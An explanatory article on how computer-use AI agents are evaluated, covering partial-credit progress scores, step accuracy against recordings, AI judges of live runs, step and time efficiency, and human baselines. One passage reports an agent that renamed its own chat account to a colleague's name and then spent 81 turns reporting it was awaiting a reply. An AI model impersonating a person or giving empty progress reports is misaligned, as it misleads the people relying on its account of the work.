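A progress score gives an agent 70% of the credit for doing 70% of a task, but the user may not get 70% of the value. Blind users in *Are We There Yet?* encountered many cases relevant to this question.

GPT-5 partly completed 431 of the 1,258 commands. If those runs earned credit for the steps it completed and its other failures counted as zero, its progress score would be about 76%, 23 points above its success rate.

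Some of this extra credit is hard to defend. One user asked the agent to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent opened the export menu and chose PDF but didn't click the final Save button, so the user had no PDF even though the agent had done most of the steps.

Other unfinished commands still produced useful results. When a user asked for the font Arial in size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but forgot the size. The user could fix the size with one more command if they noticed the mistake.

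An unfinished run can also leave the user worse off than before. The agent was once asked to create a new sheet in Excel, didn't recognise that it had finished, and kept adding sheets, which someone then had to find and delete. A score that counts only completed steps can't go below zero, so it can't reflect this damage.

The value of partial work therefore depends on how long it takes to check and repair. Suppose the hotel task takes a person ten minutes. An agent does 80% of it, and the user spends three minutes finding the wrong total and one minute correcting it. The user saves six minutes, not eight. If finding the mistake took nine minutes, the agent would have saved no time. Checking is likely to take longer for blind users, whose screen readers present the contents of a screen one item at a time.

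The users' behaviour also suggests that they didn't value failed attempts in proportion to the steps completed. After repeated failures with advanced formatting in Word, some stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote. But several wanted help with only part of a task. One wanted the agent to "tell me where I am, what options are available" and suggest a next step. For a user who is present and wants to stay in control, help with part of a task can be all they need.

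### The case for partial credit

A progress score can distinguish between agents that have the same success rate. On OS-Marathon, five of the eight agents finished no tasks, but their field scores ranged from 3.5% to 9.9%. One of the five, GPT-5.4-mini, improved its field score from 9.90% to 27.34% after Wu and colleagues gave it a person's demonstration of the repeated part of each task. A developer who saw only the initial success rate of zero might have abandoned an approach that was working.

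Scoring each part of a task separately also helps identify what to fix. On EverydayBench, a group of cheaper agents lost credit on 8.2 of every 100 components because the output broke the required format, compared with 1.1 for four of the highest-scoring agents. The cheaper agents could recover many of those points by checking files before submitting them. The stronger agents most often lost points for claims that the cited page didn't fully support, which needs a different fix.

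### The case against it

Progress scores can understate an improvement in how many tasks an agent completes. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents under a manager model on Odysseys, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks. The single agent met 42.1% of requirements but met every requirement on only 8.5% of tasks. The team met 62.3% of requirements, an increase of about half, and met every requirement on 34.0% of tasks, a fourfold increase.

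A change can also raise progress more than success. In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let agents practise in a new environment before testing them on 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The practice raised progress by 7.0 points and success by 4.9. Neither measure can replace the other, even for judging whether a change helped.

Another weakness is the weight given to each part of a task, because careful authors can disagree about the weights and the final percentage doesn't show which ones they chose. The problem is worse when comparing benchmarks. Progress scores of 50% on OSWorld 2.0 and EverydayBench are hardly comparable, since EverydayBench gives 20% to any answer in the right format.

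Easy early points cause a similar distortion. If half of a task's checkpoints cover opening the right files and filling in a name and address, an agent can earn 50% without attempting the hard part. A checkpoint may even be satisfied before the agent starts, such as one that requires an existing file to remain unchanged. Benchmark designers can find these checkpoints by running the evaluator on the untouched starting state and seeing which ones earn credit.

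## Measuring single steps: step accuracy

Step accuracy depends on how a benchmark defines a correct step. Path matching compares each action with a recording of a person doing the task. In progress judging, a person or an AI model decides whether each step of a live run moved the agent closer to a subgoal. The two percentages often have the same name but measure different things, and neither can be simply converted into the percentage of tasks finished.

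### Matching a recorded path

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,350 web tasks that crowd workers invented and carried out on 137 real websites. A tool saved every page and every action. The tasks average 7.3 actions, each of which pairs a page element, such as a button, with an operation (click, type or select an option).

The test never touches a website. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the saved page and the list of earlier actions, and predicts the next one. Whatever it predicts, the test then moves on to the next page in the person's recording. Deng and colleagues reported four measures:

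- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps on which the model picked the right element.
- **Operation F1** measures how far the predicted operation, including any text to type, overlaps word by word with the recorded one.
- **Step success** is the share of steps with both the right element and the right operation.
- **Task success** is the share of tasks in which every step succeeded.

On new tasks from websites that the models had seen in training, the model with the highest step success reached 55.1% on element accuracy, 75.7% on operation F1 and 52.0% on step success, and it completed 5.2% of the tasks. A smaller version of the same model had a lower step success, 50.3%, but a higher task success, 7.1%. The difference in task success is only about five tasks out of 252, so it could be chance, but a higher step score didn't guarantee more finished tasks.

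Operation F1 is the weakest of the four. Most actions on Mind2Web are clicks, and *Ponder & Press* (2024) found that answering "click" every time, without reading the page, scores over 80%.

Researchers still use path matching. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026), a study of phone agents, counts a click as correct if it lands inside the target element's borders, typed text if it matches the recording, and a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction. A separate score for aim accepts any click within 14% of the screen's width from the target. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is 151 pixels, so a click on a neighbouring button could easily count as accurate.

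### Valid routes that count as mistakes

Most computer tasks can be done correctly in several ways, but a recording shows only one. A person may save a file from the menu while the agent presses Ctrl+S. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, acknowledges that its step score may count a step as wrong when the agent uses the phone's own back action and the person tapped the app's back button.

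This distorts comparisons between agents, because agents differ in how often they choose a route other than the recorded one. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates the problem with a single decision that has three options: the recorded action, another valid action and an invalid one. To use invented numbers, suppose agent A picks the recorded action 60% of the time and the other valid action 40% of the time, while agent B picks the recorded action 70% of the time and the invalid one 30% of the time. Path matching gives A 60% and B 70%, although only B makes mistakes.

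Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* by scoring agents twice on the same 90 Mind2Web tasks, once against the recordings and once on the live websites, where a person judged the outcome. FLAN-T5-XL is a small model trained on Mind2Web's recordings. SeeAct is their agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. In the last row, a person carried out the actions that SeeAct described in words.

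| Agent | Live websites | Recording, no wrong step allowed | Recording, one wrong step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct, with a person doing the clicking | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |

SeeAct finished 37.8% of the tasks on live websites but only 3.3% under strict path matching. Path matching also ranked the agents in the wrong order. FLAN-T5-XL had a higher step success than SeeAct on all three Mind2Web test sets (53.5% to 40.2% on the first), but it finished fewer than a quarter as many tasks on live sites. FLAN-T5-XL was trained on the recordings and had learned to act like the people in them, which raises its step success but doesn't necessarily help it finish tasks on a live website.

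Sager and colleagues therefore treat task success measured against recordings as a lower bound on the true rate. They accept step success as a substitute when nothing better is available, and advise reporting a live success rate alongside it.

Some benchmarks reduce the problem by accepting more than one action per step. *OpenCUA* (2025), which introduced a set of open computer-use models, includes an offline test of 100 tasks that does this. Scores on the test correlated with success in live runs when agents were limited to 15 steps. But someone still has to think of the alternatives in advance, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with task length.

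### No mistakes to recover from

Path matching also can't test whether an agent detects and corrects its own mistakes. If the model clicks the wrong link, the test still gives it the next page on the person's path, never the wrong page. Deng and colleagues also removed unnecessary steps from 187 recordings, so a model tested on them rarely gets a page that a person reached by a wrong click.

Scoring steps against a recording can make an agent look better or worse than it is. The agent may score well on later pages that it would never have reached after its first error, or lose credit for an error that it would have undone by pressing "back". *UItron* (2025), a report on a family of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that the same models consistently finished more tasks live than against recordings, and attributed the difference to their being able to explore and correct errors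 in a live environment.

Path matching has no useful human baseline. The person who made the recording scores 100% by definition, and a second person who did the task equally well by another route would score less. An agent's shortfall from 100% therefore measures how often its steps differ from those one person recorded.

Step accuracy tests use saved pages that never change, so the results are repeatable. The tests can't damage anything, and a developer can score thousands of steps without the expense of running a virtual machine. This makes step accuracy reasonable for checking a model during training, as long as the developer doesn't treat it as a success rate.

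### Judging the steps of a live run

Progress judging does not rely on a single recorded route. The most detailed example is *OSWorld-Pro*, which a team at NVIDIA published in September 2026. Its 305 tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on the ones before it. Checkpoint scoring, by contrast, is based only on the final state. In *OSWorld-Pro*, 117 tasks involve applications that other benchmarks rarely cover, 109 need at least four applications, and 79 run on unfamiliar versions of Linux.

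An AI model split each task into subgoals, and people corrected the list. Annotators then went through recorded agent runs and answered four questions about every step, in order:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working toward, if any?
2. Was that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress toward it?
4. Did the step complete it?

If annotators answer "no" on feasibility, they must also answer "no" to the next two questions. The annotators' guide uses the example of a presentation that needs a new slide at the end. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, the step targets the subgoal "create a slide at the end of the presentation". The step counts as progress if the click moves the task along, and as completion only if the required slide now exists.

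Checking work that the agent has already confirmed doesn't count as progress. A check counts only if it changes what the agent should do next, for instance by revealing that the earlier approach was wrong. A careful agent that reopens a file to make sure it saved can therefore lose step accuracy.

The benchmark contains 67,264 human labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. The work took more than 5,000 person-hours, at 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer labelled each run without seeing the annotator's answers, then compared the two sets and sent the task back if they disagreed on more than 5% of the steps.

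### How well people and the model judge agree

People can't spend 20 hours on every run of every new model, so the NVIDIA team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the judge for its comparison of agents. The team first tested the judge against the human labels. The table reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), and macro-F1, which averages the scores for "yes" and "no" answers so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

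| Question about the step | Two people, kappa | Two people, macro-F1 | Judge and people, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The judge is nearly as reliable as a second person on which subgoal a step targets and whether the step completes it. It is much less reliable on progress and least reliable on feasibility. People marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at an infeasible subgoal, while the judge marked only 5.1%. With reasoning switched off, the judge came closer to the human figure, at 9.7%. Feasibility is hard to determine from screenshots because a menu option that seems missing may be inside an unopened submenu.

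The share of steps that advance a subgoal depends on the judge's two weakest labels. The calculation excludes steps aimed at infeasible subgoals, so if the judge wrongly labels those subgoals feasible, the steps count as failures and probably lower the figure. The share of subgoals completed is more reliable. The judge's final verdict on a subgoal matched the annotator's in 94.1% of cases, and a reviewer's verdict matched the annotator's in 95.6%.

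Agreement also depends on what the judge has to find, and recognising that an agent has finished something is apparently much easier than recognising where it began to go wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agent runs that people had already labelled. On command-line tasks, the best model found it in 32.3% of runs. Two people agreed on the location with a kappa of 0.73.

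OSWorld-Pro's results for its judges include a row called "Human Performance", with a score of 96.0% at the level of whole tasks. This score measures how closely a reviewer's labels matched an annotator's. The benchmark has no results from people attempting the tasks, so the 18-point difference between the best agent's 77.7% and this score doesn't measure the gap between agents and people.

### Three measures, three rankings

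The benchmark reports all three kinds of score for the same runs, with one run per task. Step accuracy is the percentage of steps that made progress, out of those that targeted a feasible subgoal. A task counts as complete if the agent completed every subgoal that people had marked feasible.

| Model | Steps that advanced a subgoal | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
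| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 93.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80.0% | 54.9% | 32.1% |

By steps, the order is Opus, Qwen, Sol. By subgoals, it is Sol, Opus, Qwen. By tasks, it is Opus, Sol, Qwen.

Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model with downloadable weights, scores as well as Sol on steps but completes fewer than half as many tasks. Step accuracy covers only the steps an agent takes. If an agent gets stuck on the fifth of nine subgoals and stops, the steps it never took toward the last four don't lower its step accuracy. The subgoal and task measures do count that missing work.

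Sol and Opus swap ranks because Sol gets further in the tasks it fails. The formula from the previous section, which splits a progress score into finished and unfinished tasks, gives a rough estimate of how far each model got. If all tasks are treated as equally long, Sol completed about 73% of the subgoals in the tasks it didn't finish, Opus about 40% and Qwen about 34%. In a failed task of nine subgoals, Sol would therefore miss two or three on average, and Opus five or six.

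Some of these differences are too small to rely on. Sol and Qwen are 1.1 points apart on step accuracy, where the judge is least reliable. Opus completed about nine more tasks than Sol out of 305. Sol also judged its own runs, although it ranked itself below four Claude models on completed tasks. Each step percentage is based on thousands of steps, but the percentages are less precise than they would be if steps within a task were independent.

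### Finding faults by type of action

OSWorld-Pro also breaks its step scores down by type of action. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most on its predecessor in dragging and moving the pointer, where the share of steps that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. For clicks, the share rose from 86.3% to 92.5%. The task completion rate barely moved, from 76.7% to 77.7%, so it didn't reflect these improvements. For MiniMax M3, only 39.0% of clicks made progress. In one run, the model tried to close a window and repeatedly missed the small x in the corner.

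Other tests measure only clicking. ScreenSpot-Pro shows a model a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and asks it to locate one element. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence that the new model locates elements more accurately, but the test allows only one attempt. In a live run, an agent that misses a button can see that nothing happened and try again.

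### Do small errors multiply?

The calculation for independent checkpoints works for steps too. If a task needs thirty right steps and an agent gets 95% of its steps right, it will finish

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

or 21% of such tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, presents this as the textbook account of why long tasks are hard, but calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

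OSWorld-Pro shows how far off the calculation can be. Sol took an average of 53 steps per task, and 78.9% of its steps advanced a subgoal. If every step had to advance a subgoal and steps were independent, Sol would have finished 0.789<sup>53</sup> of its tasks, or three or four in a million. It finished 74.8%. Under the same assumptions, it would have needed to get about 99.5% of its steps right to reach that rate.

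Much of the difference comes from harmless steps that don't advance a subgoal, such as waiting for a page to load, looking in the wrong menu or checking a file twice. They take time but don't damage the result. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal and still completed every subgoal.

**Recoverable errors** are real mistakes that the agent later repairs. If the agent with 95% accuracy repaired half of its mistakes, only 2.5% of its steps would leave a lasting error, and it would finish 47% of the thirty-step tasks instead of 21%. If it repaired 90% of its mistakes, it would finish 86% of the tasks.

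How often agents recover depends on what counts as a mistake. Rahman and colleagues counted only decisions that were wrong on the evidence available and took the run off every path to a solution. In their tests on software repair, command-line work and data analysis, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with such a mistake. Software agents often recovered because they could see failing tests and error messages. Command-line agents more often noticed the problem but stayed stuck. None of these runs involved a desktop screen, so the recovery rate for clicking and typing could be quite different.

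**Correlated failures** leave more runs with no mistakes, as with checkpoints, because mistakes cluster in fewer runs. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. If a wrong step makes another one 12 times more likely and average accuracy is 95%, the chance of thirty right steps in a row is about 37%, compared with 21% if mistakes were independent.

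Clustering alone can't explain Sol's figure, however. The same calculation with 78.9% accuracy and 53 steps gives under 3%, so most of the steps that didn't advance a subgoal must have been harmless or later corrected.

One bad decision can lead to a long string of useless steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some files. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs, and the original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted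 on it.

### When errors do multiply

The simple calculation is more accurate when a task needs every step, the computer gives no sign of a mistake, and the agent doesn't check its work. For example, an agent that copies thirty amounts from receipts into a spreadsheet gets no error message for a wrong digit, and a single wrong amount fails the task if the evaluator requires all of them to be correct. At 95% accuracy per entry, the agent would get all thirty right about a fifth of the time. The rate would be higher if it compared the finished sheet with the receipts and corrected the errors it found.

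Actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, have a similar effect, because noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't help much. A long task with several of these actions may be riskier than you would expect from its step accuracy, even if most of its steps are harmless.

In path matching, a single mismatch fails the task, but even there, assuming that errors are independent can underestimate task success. The model with the highest step success in Mind2Web got 52.0% of steps right, and tasks averaged 7.3 actions. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 0.8% of tasks. It completed 5.2%, probably because some tasks were short or easy enough for it to get every step right.

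## Measuring effort: steps and time against a person

Success, progress and step accuracy don't measure how much work a result took. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed an agent on the OSWorld task of double-spacing two paragraphs. The agent took 12 minutes. They estimate that someone with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds, but both would score 1 for producing the right document.

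Testers can measure effort in steps or in time. Comparing an agent with a person is fair only if testers count the same things for both, which is harder than it sounds.

### What to count

An agent can type a whole sentence with one command, while a recording of a person typing it might show forty separate key presses. Testers usually merge consecutive keystrokes into one action, because otherwise the person would seem to have put in far more effort.

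Batching actions roughly halved Claude Opus 4.8's steps on OSWorld 2.0 but increased its number of commands, so whether batching looks more efficient depends on which unit is counted.

XLANG Lab added a three-second pause after every action on OSWorld 2.0 so that the screen could settle. At 190 single commands per task, the pauses alone take nearly ten minutes. Agents also issue their own wait commands, which made up 13.9% of the actions in XLANG Lab's analysis. People wait for pages to load too, but those waits don't appear in a list of their clicks.

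Timing a task captures the time a person spends reading the screen and deciding what to do, which a step count leaves out. Agents spend nearly all of their time this way. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, an open-source agent, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Planning the next step took 53% of the time, reviewing the previous one took 34%, and taking screenshots and carrying out actions together took about 3%.

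Steps also get slower as a run goes on, because each request to the model includes the history of all earlier steps. Late steps can take three times as long as early ones, so an agent that takes twice as many steps as necessary will usually take more than twice as long.

### A manual path for every task

Abhyankar and colleagues had two computer science graduate students work out a short path by hand for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, to find out how many steps were necessary. Many OSWorld tasks come from forum questions, so the students could often start from the posted answer. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, which an ordinary user wouldn't write. They checked each other's paths, then carried them out in the virtual machine to confirm that the evaluator passed them.

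Each task has a single-action path, which counts every action as a step, and a grouped path, which counts actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same view of the screen. In their conference slides, Abhyankar and colleagues give the example of printing a report in black and white. The checkbox and the Print button are both visible, so the two clicks form one group.

Grouping shortens some paths much more than others. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc average 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups, because most of the work happens on one sheet. Tasks in the Chrome browser drop only from 5.8 to 4.3, since many clicks open a new page that the user has to look at.

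These paths are close to the shortest the students could find, and most people would take a few wrong turns. An agent that takes twice as many steps as one of these paths contains might therefore take fewer than twice as many as a typical user.

### The Weighted Efficiency Score

The Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) combines success with the number of steps. Let *H<sub>i</sub>* be the number of steps in the human path for task *i* and *T<sub>i</sub>* the number the agent took. As before, *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first part of the score is

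$$\text{WES}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{H_i}{T_i}$$

A success in twice the necessary steps earns half a point. The second part is a penalty for long failures. If failed runs take *F* steps on average and the step budget is *B*, then

$$\text{WES} = \text{WES}^{+}\left(1 - \frac{F}{B}\right)$$

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks that each have a four-step path, with a budget of 50 steps. It finishes the first in eight steps and fails the second after 25. Its success rate is 50%, WES<sup>+</sup> is 25%, and the penalty halves that to 12.5%.

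Abhyankar and colleagues scored 16 agents from the OSWorld leaderboard, using runs that the agents' developers had published. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Step budget | Success rate | WES, single actions | WES, grouped actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 40.3% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
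| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o with screenshot and accessibility tree | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% | 5.8% |

The score of the best agent, Agent S2, falls from 41.4% to 9.6% on the strictest measure. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but those figures are 41.4 divided by 15.6 (the score on a less strict measure) and by 9.6, so they include the penalty for failures. If Agent S2's failed runs used 40% of the budget on average, the penalty would account for much of the drop, and its successful runs would have taken about 1.6 times as many steps as the single-action path.

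The penalty also depends on the budget. In the two-task example, raising the budget from 50 to 100 would lift the score from 12.5% to 18.75%, even if the agent took the same actions. Abhyankar and colleagues use each agent's own budget because they consider that fairest, but this choice makes agents with different budgets harder to compare.

They also say that WES largely preserves the leaderboard's order. That holds at the top, but GPT-4o scores slightly higher than InfantAgent on WES despite finishing fewer than a third as many tasks. An agent that finishes only a few easy tasks has fewer chances to waste steps.

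But long failures do waste time and money. Another agent, GTA1, had to make Bing the default search engine. It planned the correct click, but the model that turns plans into screen coordinates kept picking the wrong part of the window. One such loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The agent spent 72 steps in loops before reaching its 100-step limit. In GTA1's failures of more than 50 steps, such loops made up 66% of the steps.

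### Success has moved on since 2025

Those agents date from 2025 or earlier, and success rates have since doubled. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard listed the best agent at 90.2% in August 2026. Repairs to the benchmark explain part of the rise, but most of it must come from better agents.

A higher success rate doesn't show whether agents now take fewer steps. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agent runs on the original OSWorld tasks average about 30 steps, while the manual single-action paths average between 2.8 and 13.2, depending on the application. The agent average includes failed runs and tasks that span several applications, so the true excess is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is unlikely to have disappeared.

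Agents can use fewer actions than people in some settings. OpenAI quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, as finding that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Those levels are unfamiliar interactive environments that test how quickly someone works out the rules, and they differ a lot from office software.

### ComponentBench: short tasks and a stopwatch

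*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) compares agents with people on both steps and time. Its 2,910 small web tasks each centre on one control, such as a date picker or a slider. In one, the agent has to filter the middle of three similar tables and click Apply. A person needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash in four set-ups. Browser-Use is an open-source framework that gives the model the page's underlying structure as well as a screenshot. The last column compares mean times on the tasks the agent passed.

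| Set-up | Passed | Passed within the human number of steps | Passed within twice that number | Agent's time as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 95.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 89.6% | 74.7% | 82.5% | 4.7 |
| Screenshot with numbered controls | 87.1% | 73.2% | 81.4% | 4.8 |
| Screenshot only | 85.4% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 6.4 |

With Browser-Use, the agent passed the most tasks but matched the person's step count on the fewest. The true gap in effort is probably wider, because Browser-Use allows up to four actions per step, while the other setups allow only one.

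The middle column is a strict test for tasks this short. Half of them take a person two steps or fewer, so one extra click is often enough to fail it. The 85.3% within twice the human number of steps better indicates how often the agent was reasonably direct.

The human reference is also demanding, because the same person did each task twice and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter recording, while the agents had one try. Two more people later did 278 of the tasks under the same rules, and the number of actions differed by only about 5% between people. Agents that solved those tasks took between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as people, so the choice of person doesn't explain the gap.

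### Why steps and seconds disagree

Guan and colleagues' fastest set-up, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered controls, took 14.2 seconds on average, 3.7 times as long as the person, who took 3.9 seconds. The slowest, GPT-5 mini working from screenshots alone, took 21.5 times as long as the person.

Extra actions explain only part of the extra time. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 mini used 1.27 times as many actions as people on the 278 tasks but took 3.9 times as long on the full benchmark, so each action took roughly three times as long as a person's.

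Users notice time, but it is harder to measure reliably than the number of actions. When Guan and colleagues repeated their runs, the average number of actions per successful task changed by at most 0.4, while the average time changed by up to 11 seconds. They therefore base their conclusions about efficiency mainly on actions. However, action counts leave out the model's thinking time, which causes most of the delay.

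Time ratios should be reported with success rates, because times on successful tasks can also make a weak agent look better than it is. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, took 6.5 times as long as the person, compared with 7.1 times for Gemini 3 Flash with Browser-Use. But UI-TARS passed only 12.6% of the tasks, and those were quick ones that took the person 2.4 seconds on average.

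### Forty minutes against 1.6 hours

On longer tasks, the agent can appear faster than a person. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, with a progress score of 72.6%. XLANG Lab gives the human median as about 1.6 hours (96 minutes). The two figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that the agent is more than twice as fast.

- **The agent's time is simulated.** OpenAI calls its figures "latency simulations", so they aren't stopwatch times from a user's computer. The human figure isn't purely a stopwatch time either, since XLANG Lab describes some of its task times as estimates.
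- **The tasks differ.** OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the subset of tasks that work without internet access. The human median covers all 108 tasks in the June release.
- **The agent's time includes unfinished tasks.** The human figure is the time needed to complete the work. An agent that stops after five minutes with half the form empty lowers its average time.

The comparison between two agents is more useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes under the same conditions and scored lower than Astra, which took 40 minutes. Astra's time may already be out of date, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a successor that needs fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

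### Time per finished task

For a user, the relevant time is how long it takes to get a correct result, including checking the agent's work and redoing whatever it got wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a person completes an expense report correctly in 60 minutes. An agent takes 25 minutes per attempt and gets half of the reports right. Someone then has to spend 15 minutes checking each report and redo the wrong ones from scratch.

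| Average minutes per report | Person alone | Agent, then person |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 60 | 25 |
| Checking | 0 | 15 |
| Redoing failures (half of 60) | 0 | 30 |
| **Time until the report is right** | **60** | **70** |
| Part of that time the person spends working | 60 | 45 |

The agent is more than twice as fast per attempt but ten minutes slower per finished report. It still saves the person 15 minutes of work if they can do something else while it runs. Someone with a lot of other work might therefore prefer the agent, but someone waiting for the report would prefer to do it themselves.

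In general, if an attempt takes the agent *a* minutes, checking takes *c*, the person needs *h* and the agent's success rate is *S*, the average time per finished task is

$$a + c + (1 - S)\,h$$

This is less than *h* only if *S* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*h*. In the example, the agent saves time overall only if it gets more than two-thirds of the reports right, but it saves the person work if it gets more than a quarter right.

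With 40 minutes for the agent and 96 for the person, the agent would need to finish 42% of tasks if checking took no time, and 57% if it took 15 minutes. These thresholds are rough because the two times are poorly comparable. Astra's 72.6% can't be compared with them because it is a progress score and the formula uses a success rate.

The formula assumes that nothing in a failed attempt can be reused and that the checker catches every mistake. If the person could repair a wrong report in 20 minutes instead of starting again, the average would fall from 70 minutes to 50, and using the agent would save time. If the checker missed a wrong total, the figures wouldn't include the time spent fixing it later.

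## Collecting the human baseline

Researchers measure a human baseline by experiment, and their design choices can raise or lower it. A higher baseline widens the gap for an agent that trails people and shrinks the lead of one that has passed them, even though the agent's score hasn't changed.

### Who takes part

Testers can recruit novices, ordinary users of the software or trained operators. Trained operators will usually score highest, so comparing the agent with them gives the widest gap. The right group depends on who would otherwise do the work. A company that wants an agent to file expense claims should compare it with the clerks who file them now. Someone who has never edited a photo may only want to know whether the agent can edit one better than they could.

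People's scores depend on their experience with the particular software as well as on general skill. A model's training data usually includes manuals and forum posts about popular programs, which gives an agent an advantage over a person opening the program for the first time. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested people on imitations of business software they had never used, and they finished 61.2% of the complex tasks. The same paper cites WorkArena++, a set of 682 business tasks, on which people finished 93.9% after minimal training. The tasks differ, so training can't explain the whole difference. Still, a baseline from untrained people probably makes the gap look narrower than it would be in an office.

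### Time, pay and attempts

A time limit lowers the human score if some people run out of time, which narrows the gap. In OSWorld's 2024 human study, a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more, so a ten-minute limit would have turned every success among them into a failure. The agents in that study were limited to 30 minutes and 15 steps. A step limit has no natural human equivalent, but testers can easily give people and agents the same number of minutes.

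Pay affects how much care people take. A flat fee per task encourages people to work fast, while a bonus for correct results gives them a reason to check their work. Careless work lowers the human score and makes the agent look better by comparison. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI assumes that poor motivation caused some of the human errors, though the 2024 study didn't test this.

Extra attempts raise the score of whoever gets them. If a person succeeds in 70% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 91% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, because someone who can't find a menu the first time may not find it the second time either.

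Agents can get extra attempts too. Agent S3 finished 62.6% of OSWorld tasks with one run per task and 69.9% with the best of ten runs, according to figures that Cristescu and colleagues quote. The human score is 72.36%, so the extra runs cut the gap from about 10 points to about 2.5.

### Tools and scoring

Testers also decide whether people may search the web, read help pages or write scripts. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, scripts and typed commands can replace much of the clicking. Scripting helps agents that write code fluently more than it helps most people. If testers let agents use scripts but tell people to use the mouse, the gap narrows further. If people may use an AI assistant, the baseline no longer measures people working alone.

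The same evaluator should score people and agents. If a person judged the human results and a strict program judged the agents' results, only the agents would lose points for harmless formatting differences, and the gap would look wider than it is.

Scoring people and agents with the same evaluator can still favour one side. Some UI-CUBE tasks require the answer in JSON, a strict text format for data, which people had to type by hand. One misplaced comma can make the whole answer invalid, so the requirement lowers the human score for a reason that has little to do with using a computer. Language models write JSON routinely and are less likely to make this mistake.

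### Where the 72.36% comes from

The most quoted human baseline for computer use is OSWorld's 72.36% success rate. Xie and colleagues tested computer science college students who had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. They recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. Under the same conditions, people scored 88% on 100 tasks from WebArena, with a median time of 35 seconds.

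The description of the study doesn't give the number of students or how many attempted each task. The overall score of 72.36% corresponds to 267 of the 369 tasks, and the score for each application also matches a whole number of tasks, such as 7 of 15 in the email program Thunderbird. This is what one pass-or-fail result per task would produce, so each result probably comes from one student's single attempt.

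Agents could earn fractions of a point on some of the same tasks, so people and agents weren't scored by quite the same rule. The difference is probably small.

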